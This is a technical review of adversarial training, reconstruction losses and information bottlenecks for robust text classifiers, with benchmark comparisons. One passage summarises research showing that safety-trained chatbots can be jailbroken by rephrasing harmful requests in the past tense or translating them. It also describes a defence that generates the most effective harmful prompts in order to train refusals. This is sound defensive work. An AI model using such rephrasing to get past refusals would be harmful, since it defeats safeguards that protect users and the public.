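An attacker with an L2 radius of 1.5 can move the core feature from 1 to −0.5, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 0% accuracy under attack. An attack of the same size can only move the spurious feature from 3 to 1.5, which leaves its sign unchanged, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 90% accuracy. If the spurious correlation later reverses, that classifier's accuracy falls to 10%.

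| Weights (core, spurious) | Under attack, radius 0.9 | Under attack, radius 1.5 | No attack, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0, 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 4, 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 1, 1.12 | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Weights of 4 on the core feature and 1 on the spurious feature would be a good compromise, because the core feature determines the prediction when the two disagree and the spurious feature adds protection when they agree. But adversarial training with the usual log loss does not produce these weights. At radius 1.5, the slope of the loss with respect to the core weight is zero only when that weight is two thirds (1/1.5) of the length of w. The spurious weight is then √(1 − 4/9), or about 0.75, of the length, which is 1.12 times the core weight. Since the spurious feature is also three times as large, it determines the prediction whenever the two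 disagree.

With a radius below 1, using only the core feature is best. No permitted perturbation can then change the prediction, and the adversarial training loss can approach zero only if the core feature determines the prediction. Moayeri and colleagues' regression model has no such safe range of radii, because even a small perturbation adds to the squared error. A classifier has such a range if its core features are large enough compared with ε.

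The example is consistent with the guarantee from Yi and colleagues. Reversing the correlation changes the spurious feature by 6 in at least 80% of the examples, and the guarantee at radius 1.5 doesn't cover changes that large.

Since ε is usually small for text, many text classifiers may be in the safe range. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared the scale of a spurious feature, such as a negation word, with that of a sentence's core features.

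### Tests on images

Moayeri and colleagues tested their predictions on image classifiers. They compared networks from standard training with twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The twenty networks covered two sizes and two norms, with five values of ε for each norm.

ImageNet-C and ObjectNet test different kinds of shift. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to the whole picture, which affects core and spurious features alike. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, so the background no longer predicts the object. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the comparison used the ratio of accuracy on shifted pictures to accuracy on ordinary ones. This ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, but it was lower for the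 adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet.

Another test replaced each picture's background with one from either the same class or a random class, and compared accuracy. A network that ignores backgrounds should be about equally accurate on both. The gap was larger than after standard training for nine of the ten networks trained with an L2 limit and five of the ten trained with an L∞ limit. For one L2 network, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% after standard training. On Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, the gap grew for all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks.

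This is good evidence that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features in images, especially with an L2 limit. It is weaker evidence about text, where the perturbations are usually small. The study's results on damaged images also conflict with those of Yi and colleagues, who found that adversarial training with an L2 limit raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 15.0% to 36.3%, with almost no change on undamaged images.

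Moayeri and colleagues also added a slight colour shift to the training pictures of a small dataset, so that colour helped predict the class. The more strongly colour correlated with class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same shift. A gain in accuracy under attack can therefore come from a spurious feature.

### Measurements on text

Two studies tested FreeLB, which trains on several perturbed versions of each text, on a wider range of data. Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called BOSS and used it to test FreeLB on T5, a Google language model. In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared fourteen ways of fine-tuning the larger RoBERTa, including FreeLB, with three runs each.

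The table gives the change in accuracy compared with standard training, in percentage points. The BERT rows are the L2 results from Yi and colleagues, the T5 rows are from Yuan and colleagues, and the RoBERTa rows are from Kim and colleagues. Where a study used several datasets of one kind, the figure is the average across them.

| Model and task | Familiar text | Other datasets | Text chosen or made to fool a model |
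|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | +0.3 | +1.5 | – |
| BERT, NLI | +0.2 | +1.7 | – |
| T5, sentiment | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| T5, toxicity | −1.5 | −1.2 | +6.1 |
| T5, NLI | +0.4 | +2.1 | −0.1 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 0.0 | +0.2 | +3.8 |
| RoBERTa, NLI | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

On other datasets, the clearest gains are for BERT, the oldest model, on the mildest shifts. Altinisik and colleagues got similar gains of about one point on Yelp with PGD.

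All these figures are averages over whole datasets, so they cannot show whether a classifier relied less on negation words or identity terms.

#### BOSS

The T5 averages combine very different results on individual datasets. In sentiment analysis, FreeLB gained 1.5 points on film reviews but lost 2.0 on tweets. The NLI gain comes almost entirely from ContractNLI, where the model must judge whether a contract supports a given statement. Accuracy rose from 37.1% to 40.9%, but two models used without fine-tuning both scored exactly 46.3%, probably by giving every example the same label. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons better about contracts.

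The largest gain was on AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments that Yuan and colleagues made by running automated attacks on comments from the training source. These attacks are close to what adversarial training optimises against. In a separate analysis, Yuan and colleagues found that models more accurate on ordinary comments tended to be less accurate on AdvCivil, so some of the gain may be connected with the 1.5-point drop on ordinary comments. On adversarial NLI (ANLI), where people wrote the hypotheses to fool a model, accuracy stayed at about 36%, little better than guessing among three labels.

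The toxicity figures are also doubtful because the preprint gives two different sets of scores for standard training. Against the second set, the gain on AdvCivil is 12.9 points instead of 6.1, and a loss of 0.9 points on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written toxic comments, becomes a gain of 2.2.

The comparison may also mix two model sizes. Yuan and colleagues say they applied the methods to T5-base, but their sentiment scores for standard training are identical to those they report elsewhere for T5-large. If the standard scores come from T5-large, the comparison understates FreeLB's gain.

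Yuan and colleagues conclude that standard training remains a strong baseline. Of the five alternatives they tried, only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets, and it did not help consistently. That count includes datasets from two tasks that are not text classification.

Changing the model made more difference than adding FreeLB. A 3-billion-parameter T5 with standard training scored 46.0% on ANLI, about ten points above the smaller model with or without FreeLB. On DynaSent, a sentiment dataset built to be difficult for models, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 77.2% with a few examples in its prompt, compared with 47.9% for FreeLB. Yuan and colleagues warn that the large models may have seen some of the test data in pretraining. These are 2023 models, but both differences are much larger than a gain of one or two points.

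#### A trade-off between two kinds of robustness

Kim and colleagues found that stronger results on adversarial text, which is written to fool a model, often came with weaker results on other datasets. RIFT, an adversarial fine-tuning method from 2021, gained 4.4 points on adversarial text in sentiment analysis and 4.7 in NLI, but lost 2.2 and 2.0 points on other datasets, several times the spread between runs. SMART gained 3.8 and 3.7 points on adversarial text but lost 0.3 and 1.0 on other datasets. FreeLB gained 0.2 and 0.6 points on other datasets, which is about the spread between runs.

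The gains on text made to fool a model overstate the benefit of adversarial training. Part of this test set consists of texts that TextFooler altered until a BERT or RoBERTa model with standard training misclassified them, which puts standard training at a disadvantage. Almost any change to the training procedure helped. Deleting random words during training, without searching for changes that hurt the model's performance, gained 3.2 points in sentiment analysis and 3.9 in NLI.

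Kim and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can make a network lose useful knowledge from pretraining. When they gave the adversarial loss more weight, the network's internal features moved further from those of the pretrained model. Their method, ROAST, perturbs the embeddings but at each step updates only a sample of the parameters, mostly those most important for the task. It gained 0.6 points on other sentiment datasets but lost 0.4 on other NLI datasets.

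Penalising the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained parameters, without using perturbations, did slightly better than FreeLB on other datasets. It gained 0.4 points in sentiment analysis and 0.7 in NLI. This supports the idea that keeping what the network learned in pretraining helps under distribution shift, although the gains are again close to the spread between runs.

#### GLUE-X

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, tested 21 pretrained models on 15 datasets that differ from the models' training data. They did not try adversarial training, but their results show how much accuracy there is to recover. On average, the models lost about 20% of their score. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, and RoBERTa-large fell from 87.8 to 71.6. Human annotators scored 81.3 on the same tests.

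The three-point difference between ELECTRA-large and RoBERTa on the shifted data is larger than most of the gains from adversarial training in the studies above. Training the classification head first and then the whole network also helped slightly. GLUE-X would be a suitable benchmark for an adversarially trained classifier because it includes HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

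Recent research mostly concerns attacks on generative models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that adversarial training improves robustness to the types of attack used in training, which fits the earlier results on spam messages.

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from OODRobustBench, a 2024 benchmark of image classifiers. The classifiers' robustness to attack fell considerably under distribution shift, but those that were more robust on familiar data also tended to be more robust on shifted data. These results measure resistance to attacks on shifted data, not whether adversarial training raises accuracy there.

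*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for poor transfer, based on chatbots that should refuse harmful requests. Even after adversarial training, a chatbot may answer a request it would normally refuse when the user rephrases it in the past tense or translates it into another language.

They divide the remaining error into two parts, one from failing to find the worst perturbation near a training example and the other from training examples that cover too little of the language people use. Existing methods reduce the first part, but in their view the second explains why simple rephrasing works.

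Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), tries to reduce both:

1. Take a harmful response from an existing dataset.
2. Use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to that response.
3. Keep the 16 prompts that are most effective at getting the target model to produce harmful answers.
4. Perturb the embeddings of these prompts, and train the model to refuse despite the perturbations. A separate loss on harmless conversations keeps its other answers close to those of the original model.

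Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the average worst-case loss can differ between real and generated prompts. Let τ be the average total variation distance between the real prompts for a harmful response and the generated ones, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, the difference is at most 2Mτ. The bound is useful only if τ is small, which is hard to check. It also assumes prompts drawn directly from the diffusion model, whereas the training set contains only the most effective 16 in every 1,000.

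Hu and colleagues report that DAT resisted a range of attacks considerably better than methods that train on a fixed dataset. But they tested whether a chatbot produces harmful content, not whether a classifier assigns the right label. The chatbot is trained toward the same goal on every harmful prompt, so the generated prompts don't need individual labels. A classifier would need a correct label for each generated text, and rewording a text can change which label is correct.

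The coverage argument could still apply to classifiers. Perturbing the embeddings explores only a small region around a training text, and searching that region better adds no new topics, new styles or examples that break a spurious pattern. If poor coverage causes most of the errors on shifted data, varied new examples should help more than a stronger search. Hu and colleagues did not test this on classifiers.

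### Comparisons with reconstruction losses

None of the studies by Yi, Yuan, Kim, Yang and their colleagues tested a reconstruction loss alongside adversarial training, and none compared results across random splits, biased splits and new samples. So they can't show which of the two methods works better, or whether that depends on how the test data was sampled.

Yi and colleagues found a possible connection between the methods. They perturbed the embeddings of texts from two datasets and measured how much the network's final representation moved. It moved less in BERT than in a network with random parameters, and less in RoBERTa than in BERT. They suggest that masked language modelling gives a network some resistance to perturbations, because the network learns to work with damaged input. But the comparison did not isolate the effect of masked language modelling, because the networks also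 differ in how much pretraining they had.

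## Adding a loss for reconstructing the input

A reconstruction loss gives the network a second task to learn alongside classification. The two tasks share an encoder, and each has a head of its own. Training minimises

L(θ, u, v) = L_class(θ, u) + α L_rec(θ, v)

where θ stands for the encoder's parameters, u for those of the classification head and v for those of the reconstruction head. The weight α sets how much reconstruction counts, and α = 0 gives standard training. Only the encoder learns from both losses, so reconstruction can change a prediction only by changing the representation that reaches the classification head. Nobody needs the reconstruction head once training ends, so the finished classifier is no larger or slower than a standard one.

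### From copying to masked words

The simplest reconstruction task is copying the input. An *autoencoder* turns an input x into a representation h, turns h back into an estimate of x, and is trained to reduce the difference between x and the estimate. If h has fewer entries than x, the network has to find a compact description of the input, but if h has more, the network can pass the input straight through and reconstruct it perfectly without learning any useful features. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes this failure and the constraints researchers devised to prevent it.

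BERT represents each word piece with 768 numbers, far more than it needs to record which of about 30,000 possible pieces it was. A plain reconstruction loss on those vectors would therefore probably teach it very little.

Denoising prevents the network from minimizing the loss by simply copying its input. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008), Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues proposed corrupting part of the input and training the network to recover the original. Larochelle's lecture slides, *Denoising autoencoder*, list two kinds of corruption: setting randomly chosen inputs to zero and adding Gaussian noise. In both cases, the loss compares the output with the clean input. To fill in a missing entry, the network has to learn how the entries depend on one another.

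Vincent and colleagues trained networks to denoise inputs before training them on labels. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010), they built deep networks by training one denoising layer on top of another. Later work trained networks on denoising and classification at the same time. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* added a denoising loss to a handwritten-digit classifier, with a multiplier that plays the same role as α.

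In *Supervised autoencoders*, Le, Patterson and White (2018) proved that adding a reconstruction loss makes the training of linear networks *uniformly stable*, which means that replacing one training example changes the loss on any example only slightly. This stability limits the gap between performance on the training data and on new examples from the same source, but it guarantees nothing under distribution shift. In their experiments, the added loss never harmed performance and sometimes improved it significantly.

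Masked language modelling is denoising for text, with hidden words as the corruption. If M is the set of hidden positions and x̃ the text with those words hidden, the loss is

L_MLM = −(1/|M|) Σ over j in M of log p(xⱼ | x̃)

With two hidden words whose correct values get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.50.

Computing this loss requires only the task's training texts, not labels or extra data. In natural language inference, the premise often helps to fill a gap in the hypothesis, so the loss rewards the encoder for relating the two sentences, which is close to the core feature. In toxicity detection, though, it also rewards the encoder for learning that insults and identity terms occur together, which is another form of the spurious association.

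### Recovering features from the output

Sometimes the encoder learns a core feature and the head hardly uses it. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tackle this with a loss that reconstructs the encoder's features from the classifier's output:

L_FRR = ‖f(x) − T(Wᵀf(x))‖

Here f(x) is the representation, and Wᵀf(x) is the vector of the head's scores before they are converted to probabilities. T is a second small model, often a single matrix, trained to recover f(x) from the scores. The loss is low only if the scores carry information about many features.

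They attribute the neglect to networks learning simple features many times over. They trained a small network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 5 in images where the background colour also predicted the digit, though less reliably than the shape did. Of the network's 32 final features, 26 tracked colour and 4 tracked shape.

Copies of a feature matter because standard training drives a linear head towards the *maximum-margin* solution, the smallest weights that still classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. Addepalli and colleagues worked out these weights for two equally informative features, x₁ and x₂. If each appears once in the representation, both get a weight of 1. If there are d copies of x₁, each copy gets a weight of 2/(d + 1), and so does x₂. With five copies, x₁ has a total weight of 5/3 and x₂ has only 1/3.

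Suppose a positive example has x₂ = 1, and a shift has moved x₁ from 1 to −0.5. The head trained without copies gives a score of 0.5, which is still correct, but the head trained with five copies gives −0.5, which is wrong.

They proved that, in this example, a head that minimises the reconstruction loss while classifying every input correctly gives x₁ and x₂ equal total weight again. In the proof, they measured the error by its largest entry, so five copies of x₁ count no more than one. Their experiments used either this measure or the sum of the absolute errors. The sum counts each copy separately, and the proof does not apply to it.

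Retraining only the digit classifier's head with this loss raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 59.1% to 64.9% and lowered accuracy on familiar data by 0.3 points. The output correlated more strongly with the colour features (0.71) than with the shape features (0.65), so the head still relied heavily on colour.

Training the encoder and head together on this loss can backfire. The encoder could fill the whole representation with copies of one simple feature, which would be very easy to reconstruct. Addepalli and colleagues avoid that by working in stages:

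1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Freeze the encoder and retrain the head with the feature-reconstruction loss.
3. Freeze the head and fine-tune the encoder with the same combination of losses.

*Towards neural networks robust to distributions shifts*, Netrapalli's slides on the same work, adds two conditions. The representation must already be fairly diverse, and the core and spurious features must vary separately to some extent. The slides also report a score of 67.9 on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets with distribution shifts, against 63.3 for standard training. Adding a method based on adversarial training of the final layer raised the score to 68.4.

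All of this evidence comes from images. A text classifier with two labels must reconstruct hundreds of features from only two scores, so most of the reconstruction will be poor whatever head is used. The digit classifier improved even with a single score, which is mildly encouraging.

### Why denoising can favour a core feature

Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, give a reason that denoising the input might reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In their model of the data, each example has a label y and a spurious attribute s. Each is either +1 or −1, and the two agree in most of the training data. The core feature is y plus random variation with variance σ²_core, and the spurious feature is s plus random variation with variance σ²_spur.

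Now add noise with variance σ²_noise to a feature x, and try to recover x by multiplying the noisy version x̃ by a weight w. The average squared error is

E[(x − w x̃)²] = E[x²] − 2w E[x x̃] + w² E[x̃²]

Its slope is zero at w = E[x x̃] / E[x̃²]. The noise has a mean of zero and is independent of x, so E[x x̃] = E[x²] and E[x̃²] = E[x²] + σ²_noise. If the feature has a mean of +μ in half the examples and −μ in the other half, then E[x²] = σ² + μ². The best weight is therefore

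w = (σ² + μ²) / (σ² + μ² + σ²_noise)

With μ² = 1, a noise variance of 1, a core variance of 0.6 and a spurious variance of 0.1, the weight is 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62, for the core feature and 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, for the spurious one. The reconstruction task gives more weight to the core feature even though it does not use the labels.

When a spurious feature varies less around its two values than the core feature does around its own, the spurious feature is the cleaner signal. Earlier work by Sagawa and others found that linear classifiers then tend to rely on it. The reconstruction task instead favours the core feature in this situation.

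The argument holds only if the spurious feature varies less. The table keeps the core feature as above and changes the spurious one.

| Feature | μ² | Variance | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Spurious, varies less | 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Spurious, varies more | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Spurious, varies less but on twice the scale | 4 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

In the last two rows, denoising favours the spurious feature. The formula depends only on the feature's overall size, σ² + μ², and not on the label. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that both features have the same μ², so their variances alone determine which one denoising favours.

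The weights also depend on the noise. With a noise variance of 0.1, they are 0.94 for the core feature and 0.92 for the spurious one. With no noise, both are 1, so plain copying favors neither feature in this model.

It is hard to say which row describes real text. The assumption looks plausible for negation, because a negation word is either present or absent, while sentences can contradict each other in many ways. It looks much less plausible for topic or writing style, which affect words throughout a text and so help to predict many of the masked ones. The formula also assumes that features are recovered one at a time, which isn't how masked language modelling works, so it is at best a rough guide.

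### The shared layer's capacity

The reconstruction loss can favor one feature over another without affecting the classifier. If the shared layer has room for both features, it can encode both, and the classification head can still rely on the spurious one.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic training points, with s and y agreeing in 900 of them. The shared layer multiplied the core feature by one number and the spurious feature by another, then passed the results to both heads. The absolute values of the two numbers had to add up to 0.1 (a tight layer) or 10 (a loose one). The reconstruction head's weights also had a fixed overall size, so that head could not use a large weight to offset a small number in the shared layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

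| Training | Tight layer | Loose layer |
|---|---|---|
| Classification alone | 64.15% | 48.30% |
| Classification and reconstruction | 94.02% | 0.0% |

The tight layer's weights are limited to a total of 0.1, far below the ideal weight for either feature, so the two features compete. A small weight w reduces half the squared error by about w · E[x²], which is 1.6w for the core feature and 1.1w for the spurious one. Putting all the weight on the core feature therefore reduces the reconstruction loss most, and the classification head then receives little besides that feature.

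The loose layer has no such competition, so the reconstruction loss can be low even when the spurious feature has the larger weight, as long as the core feature has enough weight. A worst-group accuracy of 0.0% is what a classifier would get using only the spurious feature, since that feature points to the wrong class in the groups where s and y disagree. Adding reconstruction was therefore much worse than leaving it out.

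The 94.02% in the table doesn't fit the stated set-up. With a core variance of 0.6, a linear classifier that uses only the core feature is right about 90% of the time in every group, and no linear classifier has a higher expected accuracy in its worst group. With about 250 test points per group, a result of 94.02% is very unlikely to be luck. It would make sense if 0.6 were the standard deviation, which would allow about 95%. The reconstruction weights would then be 0.58 and 0.50, in the same order as before, so the argument would still hold.

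This seems to clash with a comment in the NIPS reviews of *Supervised autoencoders* (2018). The reviewer observed that reconstruction's benefit was most notable in networks with more capacity, because they used it for reconstruction instead of overfitting the labels. But overfitting is a different problem from relying on a spurious feature. Extra capacity is harmless if the network uses it for reconstruction, but harmful if it lets the network keep a spurious feature that the classification loss favors.

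For BERT, nobody can assign one number to each feature, so Kulkarni and colleagues penalised the size of the final representations instead:

L = L_class + α L_MLM + λ (‖h_class‖₁ + ‖h_MLM‖₁)

Here h_class and h_MLM are the input vectors to the two heads, and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The penalty pushes these entries towards zero. It is only loosely related to the synthetic experiment, because penalizing activations restricts the encoder indirectly, and the gains on real datasets were much smaller.

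### The case for discarding detail

A well-developed argument holds that training should do the opposite and make the encoder discard information. Only a small part of the information in a text is needed to predict its label, and the classifier can misuse anything else the representation contains.

The *information bottleneck* makes this precise using mutual information, I(X; Z), which measures how much the representation Z reveals about the input X. Training minimises

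β I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

so it rewards information about the label Y and penalises information about the text. A reconstruction loss works against the first term. The mutual information equals H(X) − H(X | Z), where H(X) is the uncertainty about the text and H(X | Z) is what remains once Z is known. If the reconstruction loss is the negative log probability of the whole text given Z, its average is never below H(X | Z), so

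I(X; Z) ≥ H(X) − L_rec

Lowering the reconstruction loss forces the representation to keep more information about the input, but the bottleneck is meant to reduce that information. The conflict is less direct for masked language modelling, because that loss measures how well the model predicts the hidden words from the visible ones.

*Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) applies the bottleneck to BERT in a model called VIBERT. A small added network turns BERT's sentence vector into a mean and a variance for each entry of a shorter vector z. During training, the classification head receives only a random draw of z, and a penalty on the distance between z's distribution and a reference distribution encourages more noise. Information stays in z only if it lowers the classification loss by more than it raises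 the penalty. At test time, the head uses the mean.

Their argument for robustness is that superficial cues are redundant once the representation holds the deeper features, since the underlying task can be solved without those cues. They also suppose that it takes many superficial cues to match a few deep features, so a compressed representation should keep the deep ones.

VIBERT's test results are better than those of most methods in this field. When trained on 6,000 examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI, it beat standard fine-tuning on 13 of 15 NLI test sets, by an average of 5.5 points after training on SNLI and 3.8 after MultiNLI. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters gained about one point in the same comparison.

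However, they chose VIBERT's settings separately for each test set, using labelled development examples from that set. Such examples are not available when the shift is unknown. The benefit on familiar data also shrank as the training set grew. With SNLI, it fell from 2.7 points with 200 training examples to 0.4 points with 6,000.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations of the hypotheses alone. On MultiNLI, this classifier's accuracy was 44.0% with the standard encoder and 35.8% with VIBERT's, where chance is 33%. So compression removed most of the cues that make the hypothesis alone predictive. The evidence is a little ambiguous, because an encoder that discards most of its input will also fail many other probes.

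*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) addresses adversarial attacks. It bounds the difference between how much information the representations of ordinary and attacked texts carry about the label. The bound falls as each word's representation keeps less information about the word, which suggests compression as a defence. But the bound also contains a constant that compression cannot reduce, so compression does not guarantee a small bound.

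In addition to a compression term, InfoBERT's objective has a term that increases the information the sentence representation shares with selected words. To select them, InfoBERT ranks the words in a text by how strongly the loss responds to a change in their embeddings. It leaves out the top-ranked words, which are easy targets for an attack, and the bottom-ranked words, such as punctuation, which contribute little. It uses the words in between, for example those ranked between 50% and 80%.

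InfoBERT raised BERT's accuracy from 0.0% to 36.7% on SNLI texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the standard BERT. This is one of the biggest reported gains, but it needs careful interpretation because the standard model failed on those texts by construction. On texts altered to fool RoBERTa, InfoBERT raised BERT's accuracy only from 44.9% to 45.4%. On the human-written examples in ANLI, it gained 2.2 points with BERT and 3.0 with RoBERTa. None of these tests measured accuracy by group.

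*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports that hiding the names of biomedical entities during training made predictions more stable when the test texts were altered. The method hides words as masked language modelling does, but the network doesn't have to recover them. The researchers chose what to hide, which worked because they could say in advance that a drug's name should not determine what kind of study an article describes.

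### When each argument holds

Compression removes a spurious feature only if that feature is redundant, which depends on how well the encoder identifies the core feature. In an invented example, the encoder identifies the core feature correctly in 90% of texts, a spurious feature matches the label in 90% of the training data, and the two kinds of error are independent. The lowest possible average loss is about 0.33 with the core feature alone and about 0.18 with both, so the spurious feature is far from redundant and a bottleneck is likely to keep it. If the encoder identified the core feature perfectly, the spurious one would add nothing, and any penalty on information would remove it.

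Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expect deep features to take less information to record than superficial ones. That may be true of NLI, where the cues in hypotheses are scattered over many words. But an identity term in a comment takes very little information to record, while deciding whether the comment is toxic may take a lot. A toxicity classifier with a tight limit on how much information it can keep could well keep the identity term.

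A reconstruction loss is useful when the encoder has lost or never learned the core feature because a spurious one was enough to keep the training loss low. It works only if the core feature helps reconstruct the input, and it does not correct a classification head that relies more on the spurious feature when both are available. Compression is more suitable when the encoder already represents the core feature well but also uses unnecessary cues.

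The two approaches are more alike in practice than in theory. Kulkarni and colleagues add reconstruction but restrict the shared representation, and InfoBERT compresses words but protects some of them. Both methods are meant to control which information is kept. Neither study compared reconstruction with a bottleneck on the same data, so the choice between them rests mostly on theoretical arguments.

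### Choosing the settings

The loss weight α is hard to interpret because the classification and reconstruction losses have different scales. Uniform guessing between two labels gives a loss of 0.69, while uniform guessing among 30,000 word pieces gives 10.3. Pretraining greatly reduces the reconstruction loss, but α = 1 still doesn't mean the tasks have equal influence. Kulkarni and colleagues tried values of about 0.37, 1 and 2.72 on real data, and 10 in their synthetic multitask models.

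Within that range, α made little difference to worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.09 on the Waterbirds images and 0.06 on a small version of CivilComments. The weight λ on the size of the representations mattered more, with correlations of 0.41 on Waterbirds and −0.30 on CivilComments. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that smaller values of λ are better, but on Waterbirds, models with larger values tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. A value of λ that works well on one dataset may therefore work poorly on another.

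The masking rate sets the difficulty of the reconstruction task. BERT's original pretraining selected 15% of the word pieces for prediction. A much lower rate gives the model few predictions to learn from in each text, and a much higher rate leaves too little context to make them. The study of medical articles tried hiding 30%, 50% and 100% of the entity names. These rates are not directly comparable with BERT's, because even hiding every entity name leaves the rest of the text intact.

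It is safer to classify the unmasked text and run masked language modelling on a separate copy, because masking can hide the words that determine the label. At a masking rate of 15%, a text whose label depends on two particular words keeps both only 72% of the time. Using separate copies requires two passes through the encoder for each text, which roughly doubles the training compute.

Kulkarni and colleagues used equal batch sizes for the two tasks and summed the gradients from both before each update. Alternating updates between the tasks is simpler to program, but one task's step can then partly undo the other's.

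They shared the entire encoder and kept only the heads separate, reusing the word-prediction head from BERT's pretraining and adding a new single-layer head for classification. Giving reconstruction more layers of its own would weaken the method, because those layers could do work that the shared layers would otherwise have to do. Even with the entire encoder shared, the reconstruction loss affects a BERT classifier only indirectly. The classification head uses the vector of a marker at the start of the text, while the word-prediction head uses the vectors at the positions of the hidden words, so nothing forces the marker's vector to contain the information in the other vectors.

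The reconstruction task should also be one the network can already do. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend using the encoder's own pretraining task. For BERT, this is masked language modelling, which worked better than predicting the next word. They also found that the method needs a pretrained network, and suggest this is because a small labelled dataset contains too little text to learn reconstruction from scratch.

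### When one task crowds out the other

A rough calculation shows when reconstruction starts to damage classification. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the encoder's parameters. A small step of size η along the combined gradient changes the classification loss by about

−η (‖g_c‖² + α g_c · g_r)

If the classification gradient g_c and the reconstruction gradient g_r point in similar directions, both losses fall. If they conflict, the classification loss rises when −α g_c · g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖². Suppose ‖g_c‖ = 1 and g_c · g_r = −1.5. With α = 1, ‖g_c‖² + α g_c · g_r is −0.5 and classification gets worse, while with α = 0.5 it is 0.25 and classification still improves. An occasional conflict in a noisy batch matters little, but a persistent one is a reason to lower α.

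If the classification loss on the training data levels off well above its value under standard training, reconstruction is probably taking too much of the encoder's capacity. The penalty on the representation can also keep this loss high. In VIBERT, when the weight on compression was too high, training and validation losses both rose sharply because too little information was left to tell the classes apart.

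If the reconstruction loss on held-out text rises above the pretrained network's starting value, classification is overwriting what the encoder learned in pretraining, and α may be too small. If the loss rises on held-out text while falling on the training text, the network is memorising the passages, which is a real risk when it trains on the same few thousand texts for up to 50 epochs. Giving reconstruction more weight would then make the memorising worse, and it is better to stop earlier or add unlabelled text from the same source.

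## What reconstruction losses gain in experiments

Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT with masked language modelling (MLM) and a penalty on large activations. On CivilComments, where the known spurious features are identity terms, worst-group accuracy was 6.9 percentage points higher than with standard training. On MultiNLI, where they are negation words, it was 2.1 points higher. In other studies, training with an MLM loss raised accuracy on some shifted datasets by more than ten points and left it almost unchanged on others.

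### Worst-group accuracy

Kulkarni and colleagues compared their method with standard training and three methods designed to help the worst group:

- *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a standard classifier briefly, then trains a new one with extra weight on the examples the brief training got wrong.
- *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, so every training example needs a group label.
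- *Bitrate-constrained DRO* (BR-DRO) minimises the loss under the most harmful reweighting of the examples, but considers only simple reweightings and trains without group labels.

All methods used group-labelled validation data to choose the settings and when to stop training. Only group DRO also used group labels in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

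| Training | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 |
| JTT | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 |
| BR-DRO | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.8 |
| MLM with penalty | 68.2 ± 3.2 | 69.7 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 |

MLM with the penalty closed about four fifths of the gap between standard training and group DRO on CivilComments but only a fifth on MultiNLI.

The CivilComments gain is probably too high. Kulkarni and colleagues copied the figures for standard training, JTT and group DRO on the two full text datasets from a 2022 study by Idrissi and others. When they ran standard training themselves on a small version of CivilComments, with about 5% of the comments, it reached 67.4%, six points more than the copied figure for the full dataset. Training on less data should not help that much, so the two set-ups probably differ in some other way. On the small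 version, where they ran every method themselves, MLM with the penalty gained 2.0 points over standard training.

Published figures for the rival methods also vary. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists JTT at 72.6% on MultiNLI with the same BERT model. That is five points above the JTT figure that Kulkarni and colleagues used and three points above the result for their own method. The paper also lists 73.4% for AFR, a 2023 reweighting method that needs no group labels.

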